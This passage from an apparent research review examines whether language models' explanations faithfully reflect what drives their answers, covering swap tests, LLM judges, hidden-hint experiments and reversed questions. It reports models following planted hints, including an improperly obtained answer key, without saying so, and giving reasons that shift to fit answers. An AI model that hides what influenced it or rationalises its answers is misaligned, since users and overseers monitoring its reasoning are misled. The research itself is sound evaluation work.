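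The models' own explanations did better than the swapped ones in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But the swapped explanations gave around nine-tenths of the benefit. The differences are measured in normalised gain, and in accuracy they come to roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred, or less. So most of what the observers learned was information any capable model could have supplied, such as which features usually matter for a diagnosis.

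Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that outsiders lack. Some of this information might come from the hidden reasoning that many models write before they respond. That cannot be the only source, because the Gemma models did no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though the smallest one.

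Another possibility is that a model has stable opinions and expresses them each time it explains something. For example, a model might treat a short time in the job as the best sign that someone will leave. It could cite this in an explanation and apply it to the next employee without any access to how it computed the first answer. This would resemble Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people explain their choices using general ideas about causes. Such an explanation would still be informative about what changes the model's answers, but it wouldn't show that the model had observed its own computation.

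Mayne and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The swap test is too weak to support this conclusion. The other models were explaining their own answers, which happened to match on that one case, and weren't trying to explain the model in question. An outside model that had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might have noticed how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time in the job and explained its predictions just as well.

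### Explanations that misled every observer

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead people in some cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases across the ten models they report. The two smallest models had the highest rates, and the rest had rates of about 6 to 9 per cent. These figures include cases in which the observers would have been wrong without the explanation, so the share of explanations that misled all five is probably lower.

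In one dilemma, a car can continue straight into a barrier, killing the four people inside (two male doctors, a male executive and another man), or swerve and kill four people crossing on a red light (two female doctors, a female executive and another woman). GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving, which would put people outside the car in danger. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason for continuing and also chose to swerve after the swap, so both models chose the option that killed the men in both versions.

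A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Each model answered each version only once, so one reversal could be random, but two models are less likely to reverse in the same way by chance. The researchers picked this example from thousands, so it doesn't show how often gender affects such answers.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its long explanation covered her job, education, age and the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job and education, Claude predicted that she earned less. Unless the reversal was random, at least one of the two changes affected the prediction, yet the explanation included neither feature. Because both changed together, the comparison can't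 show which one was responsible.

Despite these two examples, Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models mainly conceal social bias. In the income task, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but they were about 1.6 times as common when education changed and 1.3 times as common when occupation did. The researchers suggest that models mostly have trouble describing their use of relevant features.

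The size of the gain also depended on the subject. Explanations removed 43 per cent of the observers' errors on the diabetes questions but only 6 per cent on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations increased errors on average. Observers made about 30 per cent more errors with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than without them, even though this model had one of the highest gains across all seven tasks. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations are reliable for a particular use.

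For the commercial models, stated confidence somewhat indicated how much an explanation would help observers predict the model's next answer. When Claude Opus 4.5's stated confidence was high, its explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 points for medium confidence and 3 for low. The smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Across all the models, high confidence did not indicate that the answer itself was correct.

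### Verbalised attributions and self-explanations compared

Hong and Roth used the same kind of test in June 2026 to compare verbalised attributions with self-explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small language models answered 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models were supposed to say so.

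For the attributions, a method based on SHAP ranked the passage's sentences and words by their influence on the model's answer. A fixed template reported the highest-ranked sentence, the highest-ranked word or both. In another version, GPT-4o mini turned the selected evidence into one fluent sentence. The table gives the rise in the percentage of answers that the observer predicted exactly, as a range across the three models:

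| Explanation | Rise in exact predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Template with the top sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Template with the top sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Template with the top word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

The fluent versions of the attributions were much less useful than the clumsy ones that quoted a whole sentence. An example from the paper suggests why. Asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, a model answered "Arthur Woolf". The quoted sentence also mentioned that Woolf had invented a method for reducing heat loss in 1804. The fluent version left this out, so an observer needed the full sentence to answer a question about the 1804 invention.

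This points to a problem with the whole comparison. According to the printed prompts, the observer received the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. Any explanation that quoted or described the passage could help the observer predict the next answer, even if it revealed nothing about how the model used the text. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, the observer at first predicted that the model would answer 1890. The chain of thought mentioned that the passage discussed only an Office of Western Medicine, and this fact about the passage let the observer correctly predict that the model would say the question had no answer.

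In one check on Llama 3 8B, one of the models, quoting the top-ranked sentence raised exact predictions by 16.9 points, while quoting a random sentence raised them by 4.5. So the attribution did select more helpful evidence, though some of the benefit came from seeing any part of the passage. In a second check, similar to the swap test, Llama's chains of thought raised predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

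The results also do not show that chains of thought are generally better than other self-explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the explanations the Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than the models' raw reasoning. The raw reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so its relevant parts may have been hard to find. The chains of thought in the June comparison averaged only about 33 words, and the prompt included an instruction to cite evidence from the passage.

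### How the choice of questions affects the result

Researchers can make explanations look more or less helpful by changing the second question. If it is almost the same as the first, the observer will usually be right without any help. If it is too different, the observer needs to know things that no explanation of the first answer would include. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues' work, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the model does compare weights, the observer can't predict its answer without knowing what weight it would use for a dollar bill.

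In a test with one model, Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues found that the gain from explanations shrank steadily as they let the two cases differ in more features, up to five. The gain can also disappear on other kinds of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the test to a different set of questions and reports no benefit from two Qwen models' ordinary explanations for any of five observers.

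The test is harder to apply to answers longer than a word or two. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped observers predict the summaries, but left much room for improvement with the medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A model can apply the approach it describes for summarising one article to another, but its reason for one piece of medical advice may not help observers predict its advice about a different condition.

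Realistic questions can hide a wrong explanation, because features in real records are often correlated, as age and blood pressure are. Suppose a model relies on age but its explanation cites blood pressure. If the second patient is younger and has lower blood pressure, an observer who believes the explanation may correctly predict how the model's answer will change, but for the wrong reason. Changing one feature at a time would expose the mistake, but it would also produce some unrealistic patients and miss cases in which two features matter only in combination.

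Researchers can also use the test to train models. Hase and Potts rewarded chains of thought that allowed an observer to predict the model's answers to changed questions. They chose questions on which the observer and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the observer couldn't rely on its own knowledge alone. The training improved predictions by about 2 points on varied questions of this kind, compared with 35 points on questions where the only change was a hint about the answer. Teaching a model to mention one known influence is apparently much easier than teaching it to describe its reasoning in a way that applies to new cases.

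### Random answers and different observers

A model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by asking two models every question many times. An observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent for both. Randomness accounts for some of the shortfall, especially for Qwen, but most of it must have other causes.

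Models sometimes explain that they chose at random. In one car dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily, because it had to choose and considered gender irrelevant. This explanation could be faithful, but a single answer to the changed question can't confirm or refute it. The researchers would have to ask the question many times and check whether GPT-5.2 chose each option about equally often.

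The gain from explanations also depends on the observer. The two strongest observers in Mayne and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, predicted 78 to 79 per cent of answers correctly without explanations, and explanations added about 5 percentage points. The three weaker observers started at 65 to 68 per cent and gained 11 to 12 points. Explanations also eliminated a larger share of the weaker observers' errors, about a third compared with just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

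It is risky to assume that people would benefit from explanations as much as models do. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied roughly as often as people agreed with each other. In Hong and Roth's study, however, LLM judges matched people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time on yes/no questions, where random guessing would match them half the time.

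Mayne and colleagues used no human observers, so their gains of 11 to 37 per cent are not directly comparable with the 5 per cent for Hong and Roth's volunteers. The two studies also used different questions, and the volunteers read explanations by the much older GPT-4. The volunteers may have gained less because people miss information that a language model can extract, or because GPT-4's explanations contained less of it. Giving people and models the same explanations of the same patients and employees, and requiring both to guess every time, would help to separate these possibilities.

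## Replacing human respondents with language models

Studies with people are slow and expensive. In one survey, 206 people took an average of 42 minutes each to rate the same 30 explanations, about 144 hours in total. A language model can rate them in minutes, and researchers can repeat the ratings whenever they change a prompt. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, add that doctors and other experts are hard to recruit. They suggest using models for early feedback before consulting experts.

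An LLM judge can rate a text, for example for completeness, or use it to make a decision or prediction, as the model observers did in Mayne and colleagues' study. Researchers can also have a model answer a whole survey many times, often as a different imaginary respondent each time, and treat the answers as if they came from a sample of people.

### Training models on people's ratings

The 144 hours of ratings come from Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. Each of their 30 explanations described what would have to change for an algorithm to give someone a different result. Some were sensible and others were deliberately bad, such as one in which the person's place of birth had to change. People rated each explanation on overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity.

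The researchers excluded 10 respondents, averaged the ratings of the other 196, and sorted the 240 averages into low, medium and high. They then tested whether language models could predict the right category, before and after training on four-fifths of the data:

| Model | Familiar explanations, untrained | Familiar explanations, trained | New explanations, untrained | New explanations, trained |
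|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | – | 58% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |

An explanation is "familiar" if the training data included ratings of it on other scales. Ratings on most scales rose and fell together, so those ratings partly revealed the answer. The 81 per cent for new explanations is a fairer figure, but it is based on only six explanations.

Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, but this baseline is too low for some scales. For understandability, every explanation scored at least 3.92 out of 6, so "low" was presumably never the right answer. To interpret the 81 per cent, we would also need to know how often a single respondent matches the average. People's ratings did differ. When the researchers trained Llama on four individuals' ratings instead, it predicted three of them with 87 to 90 per cent accuracy and the fourth with only 66 per cent.

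The trust scale measured whether people believed the suggested changes would bring about the desired result. On new explanations, Llama's accuracy on this scale was 50 per cent both before and after training. Even perfect accuracy would only have shown what people believe, not whether the changes would work.

### Repeating user studies with models

In 2024, Bombassei De Bona and colleagues had seven language models repeat an experiment by the psychologists Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne. Participants in the original experiment read explanations of an app's decisions about whether someone was over the drink-driving limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted further decisions, and stated their confidence.

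The researchers compared seven models with the human study on nine statistical results, such as whether the type of explanation affected confidence. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched the human study on six. The models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. If each result had two equally likely outcomes, guessing at random would match at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of seven models would do so by luck is higher.

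The models in that study are now obsolete. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 newer models on adapted versions of five human studies. They measured how closely the models' rankings of explanation types matched people's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The correlation averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.51 for advice to rejected loan applicants to 0.76 for film recommendations.

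Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order half the time. The human order can also be uncertain. In a study of how well explanations teach people to make predictions, the three groups of people scored less than five points apart, at 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent.

Kenny and colleagues explain why a judge can get the order right even when its ratings are wrong. Suppose people give one explanation 5.0 and another 4.5. A judge that rates both a point too high still puts them in the right order. But if it adds 0.2 to the first and 0.9 to the second, it gives them 5.2 and 5.4, which reverses the order. The judge gets the order right as long as its two errors differ by less than the human ratings do. Judges are therefore least reliable at ordering two texts when people rate them about the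 same, as they may when both explanations are fluent but only one is faithful.

### Well-rated explanations of energy forecasts

The energy-forecasting study that Lukassen and colleagues published in May 2026 used language models for every judgement. A program forecast the weekly electricity consumption of a house near Paris from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each put the SHAP values for 60 forecasts into words. In an earlier study, a language model had also judged explanations of this kind, scoring them between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality.

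The same two models then acted as judges. A prompt told them that they had a limited background in statistics and gave them five tasks, with 2,730 judgements in total:

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confidence without text (1–5) | Confidence with text (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
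| Predict how the forecast changes if its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Spot forecasts made from distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The judges always had the SHAP values as numbers, so the comparisons measure what the text added. The text didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task, but the estimates were imprecise, so modest benefits remain possible. In the fourth task, the effect of the text could have been anything from reducing the odds of a correct answer by a quarter to more than quadrupling them.

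The evidence that explanations raised confidence is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The text raised confidence significantly only in the second task (p = 0.002). Placebic explanations, written for a different week, raised confidence to 3.90, but the rise just missed significance (p = 0.051).

The judges were also poor at estimating errors. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had errors in the "medium" range, so a judge that always answered "medium" would have scored 48 per cent, more than the judges scored in either of the first two tasks. Their prompt included an instruction not to default to a safe middle answer. SHAP values show what moved a forecast but don't measure its error, so even an excellent description of them might not help with this task.

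The clearest result came from the last task, in which the researchers replaced the previous weeks' consumption with abnormally low values in the cold months and abnormally high ones in the warm months, then had the models explain the resulting forecasts. Judges wrongly accepted 70 per cent of these forecasts as reliable without the text and 85 per cent with it. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the texts faithfully described the SHAP values of the distorted forecasts, so a faithful description can make a decision worse.

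The instructions for writing the texts may be partly responsible. They included a question about how much confidence the forecast deserved, along with the program's typical error on undistorted data. One printed example, for an ordinary week, contains the advice that readers can "reasonably trust the prediction". If the texts for distorted weeks contained similar advice, the judges may simply have followed it.

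These results don't show how people would respond. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more than it misled the models. But people who cannot interpret a list of SHAP values might also gain more from a description in words. The confidence ratings are especially hard to transfer to people, since models matched people worst on confidence in the 2024 replication. The study does show that high scores for quality from a model do not guarantee better decisions by a model, and it gives researchers a good reason to test the distorted forecasts on people.

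### How judges differ from respondents

A language model used as a judge may know more than the people it replaces, and telling it to act like a beginner doesn't remove that knowledge. In one of the human studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted, people worked out someone's profession from a short biography, with help from an AI. The models did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their scores, so the researchers left this task out of their main results. In another study, people had learned about blood alcohol levels. The models had probably learned the standard formula in training, so the researchers replaced it with an invented rule with unnamed variables.

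Judges may also share the tendencies of the model that wrote the explanation. In the energy study, the same models wrote and judged the explanations, although Lukassen and colleagues found that favouritism towards a judge's own family did not explain the main results. Using several judges does not fully solve this, because their ratings can agree with one another but differ from people's. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two judges' ratings of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.86, but no judge's ratings correlated significantly with people's. The highest correlation with people's ratings was 0.50, for coherence, and the comparison was too small to distinguish this from chance. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges were almost unanimous on questions about causes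 and remedies, while people were more divided.

Persuasion may affect models and people differently. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which came with an AI's verdict. Three models then did the same task, using short descriptions of the participants. The verdicts explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings that other factors did not explain, compared with 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 16.8 per cent for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. The verdicts shifted all three models' ratings in the same direction as people's, but a researcher who relied on Llama would have greatly overestimated how easily an AI sways people.

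The wording and order of questions matter too. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in wording that greatly changed a question's meaning produced notable differences between models' answers and people's, even for a model trained on data from psychology experiments. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When GPT-6 Luna first rated whether following the explanation would get the request allowed, its rating of overall quality separated good advice from bad with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it rated only quality, the score was 0.89.

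GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 when asked directly whether the advice would work. The researchers checked its answers against the known outcome of following the advice, not against people's opinions. A model that is excellent at finding the right answer can still be a poor substitute for human respondents, who might get it wrong.

### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge, researchers have people label a random subset of the material and compare the answers. The percentage of matching answers is not enough, because some matches happen by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

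κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judges and people agreed 60 per cent of the time in Hong and Roth's study. If chance agreement was 50 per cent, kappa is only 0.2.

How good a kappa is depends on how well people agree with each other. A judge that reaches 0.3 may be as good as another respondent if people also reach 0.3 with each other, but not if they reach 0.9. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports agreement among people and between judges and people. On one criterion, the soundness of plans for testing an explanation, people agreed less with each other and the judges' agreement with people was only 0.48, so the researchers left that criterion out of their official scores.

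Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a test. They set aside one person at a time and check whether the judge or that person is closer to the rest. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version for surveys in which different people label different items:

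1. Draw a random sample of items, with three people's labels for each, and calculate how well the labels agree beyond chance.
2. Replace one label per item with the judge's and calculate the agreement again.
3. Repeat this many times to estimate the uncertainty.
4. Accept the judge if agreement reliably falls by no more than a tenth of people's disagreement.

If people's agreement is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the judge may lower agreement by up to 0.04. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. None passed on a dataset about persuasion, where people's agreement was 0.31 and fell to 0.18 or lower with a judge on the panel. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people's agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can then pass.

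A judge can also match human ratings by making the same mistakes as people. If respondents can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, a judge that reproduces their ratings perfectly can't either. Prediction tasks avoid this problem because they score predictions against the explained model's actual answers, but a judge's score on these tasks can't measure how much the explanations would help people.

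When a judge is imperfect but its error rates are known, researchers can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of the explanations that people find convincing (its sensitivity) and rejects 70 per cent of those they don't (its specificity). If it accepts 60 per cent of neutral explanations and 72 per cent of persuasive ones, the shares that people find convincing are 50 and 70 per cent. The judge's errors therefore reduce the measured difference from 20 percentage points to 12.

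The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both groups, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against taking for granted. If persuasive writing lowers the judge's specificity to 60 per cent, the corrected share for that group is 64 per cent instead of 70. People therefore need to label a separate sample of each kind of explanation.

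## Changing the input to see whether the stated reasons hold

Some tests give an LLM judge a much narrower task than rating an explanation. Researchers change an item in a model's input, record whether the answer changes, and have the judge check whether the model's stated reasons mention that item. If the heart-disease model reverses its diagnosis when researchers change a patient's age from 62 to 45, the judge only has to decide whether the explanation mentions age.

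Each comparison has one of four results:

| | Explanation names the item | Explanation does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | The explanation reports a driver | The explanation omits a driver |
| Answer stays the same | The stated reason may be false | There was no influence to report |

The bottom-left result, where the explanation cites an item but changing that item leaves the answer the same, is only a warning sign, because the item might be one of two causes that would each have been enough. Many tests cover only the top row, where changing the item changes the answer. A model could get a perfect score on these tests by citing everything in the input as a reason, so researchers also need cases in which the item made no difference.

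### Hidden hints

The best-known version of this test puts a hint in the prompt, such as the user's opinion about the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that models in use in 2023, such as GPT-3.5, followed the hints and then justified their answers without mentioning the hints.

In an example from Chua and Evans's experiments, a model correctly answers that the Mississippian culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. In one response, the stated reasoning is that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another response never mentions the professor and gives as its reason that the Hohokam are associated with the temple-mound culture.

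Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, acknowledged the hints more often. DeepSeek R1 described the professor's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. But R1's rate depended heavily on the hint. It was 34 per cent for a long argument for one option, 25 per cent for a black square next to an option, and close to zero when the user responded to the first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

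Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option.
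3. Young counted the hint as influential only if the answer had changed, and had changed to the hinted option.
4. For these cases, a judge read the chain of thought and decided whether it acknowledged the hint.

Hints changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly related to model size.

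Young judged every response in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method accepted any response with matching keywords, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The results for the five hints that added text to the prompt were:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
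|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure. The second column supports this, but in the third, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more than any other hint. The two methods agreed only slightly better than chance on this hint. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so we can't tell which method was right. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports that keywords alone gave an overall rate of 74.4 per cent, between Claude's 69.7 and the second method's 82.6.

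DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model itself may have changed. Each score applies to one set of hints and one judge rather than to the model in general, as does the 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

People who read only the final answer see even fewer acknowledgements. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of influenced responses referred to the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6 per cent did so in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select an answer, not to give the user reasons. The gap also varied with the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the hint appeared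 only in the reasoning in 72.2 per cent of cases when it concerned the model's supposed earlier answer, and in 38.7 per cent when it came from the professor.

### Correcting for answers that change by chance

A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Chua and Evans found that this happened around 1 to 5 per cent of the time, while their hints changed around 10 to 30 per cent of the reasoning models' answers. If the hint did not cause a change, the explanation should not cite it as a reason, and counting its absence as a failure makes the model look less faithful than it is.

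Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, first without a hint and then with one. These counts are invented:

| | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change to the hinted option | 200 | 50 |
| Changed answers that acknowledge the hint | 80 | 20 |
| Answers that change to the same option when the question is repeated without a hint | 30 | 30 |
| Uncorrected acknowledgement rate | 80 / 200 = 40% | 20 / 50 = 40% |
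| Changes that the hint probably caused | 200 − 30 = 170 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Corrected rate | 80 / 170 = 47% | 20 / 20 = 100% |

The uncorrected rate is 40 per cent for both hints. After the correction, the model's explanations seem to leave out about half of the strong hint's influence and none of the weak hint's. The calculation assumes that chance changes are as common with a hint as without one, and that the model acknowledged the hint only when it affected the answer. It gives a rate for the answers as a group but can't identify which ones changed by chance.

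*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) uses a similar correction. It takes the share of all questions on which a model follows a hint without acknowledging it, and subtracts the rate at which the model gives the same answer without a hint. In the invented example with the strong hint, this is 12 per cent minus 3 per cent, or 9 per cent. With simple hints, the corrected figure was above zero for all eleven models, but the highest was about ten times the lowest. With complex hints, little concealed influence remained, probably because a model has to work out a complex hint in its reasoning before it can use it. The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 per cent.

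Chance matches are also much rarer when the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. *CRoS* (2026) includes a question about the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, with a hint that gives a wrong answer, 0.24609375. One model set up the correct multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, which equals 0.234375, but wrote that the result was 0.24609375. The model would be very unlikely to arrive at that number without the hint. Because the stated calculation is false, the explanation is wrong as well as incomplete.

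### Reversed questions

Hints are artificial, and a model that leaves a planted hint out of its explanation might still explain ordinary answers accurately. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of two items in a comparison. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one film came out later than another, it should answer "no" when the films are swapped. A model that gives the same answer both times cannot be applying one consistent rule to one set of facts.

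Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked 200 times whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times, and its reason in the printed response was that India is in the northern hemisphere. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered no 126 times out of 200. Its reason in the printed response was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

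Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 leading models and to one that had not yet had training in following instructions. They collected ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other.
- Across all questions of that type, such as comparisons of book length, it leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
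- It did worse on the version whose correct answer went against this lean.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. It is so low partly because the model often declined to answer. For 27.1 per cent of questions, at least one of its ten responses was neither "yes" nor "no". When the model was allowed much more reasoning, this fell to 6.5 per cent, and the share of flagged pairs rose slightly.

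The low rates also include some false alarms. When the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, only 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. Ambiguous questions had been a bigger problem in earlier versions of the study, where the rates ranged from 3.2 to 19.6 per cent. The researchers removed most of these questions and estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining ones are ambiguous.

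A flagged pair doesn't always mean the stated reasons were false. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the two explanations relied on different facts, such as different release dates for the same film. Perhaps the wording of the question affected which date the model recalled, and the model then used that date as it said it did. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the model chose facts to suit the answer, because the errors consistently favoured one answer. The clearest cases are the 18 per cent or so in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, because faulty recall can't explain them.

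### Editing one concept at a time

Reversed questions can show that something is wrong with an explanation without showing what drove the answer. To find out what did, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edited one concept at a time. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and personality but never gender.

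The researchers automated this approach. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as age, gender and skills, and wrote versions in which one concept was different or missing. The model under study answered each version 50 times. Matton and colleagues then calculated the effect of each concept from the change in its answers:

effect = Σ p′(y) · log( p′(y) / p(y) )

Here *p(y)* is how often the model gives answer *y* to the original question and *p′(y)* is how often it gives that answer after the edit. If there are several edits to one concept, the researchers average their effects. The effect is zero when the answers don't change. For the nursing applicants, it is

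0.70 · log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each concept affects the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it. The score is high if the model mostly cites concepts that strongly affect its answers.

One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

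| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they stabilise each score with information from the other questions. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be settled, and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore made it more cautious, but its explanations left this out. Matton and colleagues attribute the caution to safety training, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this.

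On the same question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "undetermined" whatever the researchers changed, so each of the three concepts had an effect of only 0.03. It still received a score of 0.45, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.18 to 1.00. Because the score is a correlation, it can't show whether the model named the right influences when nothing in the question affects the answer.

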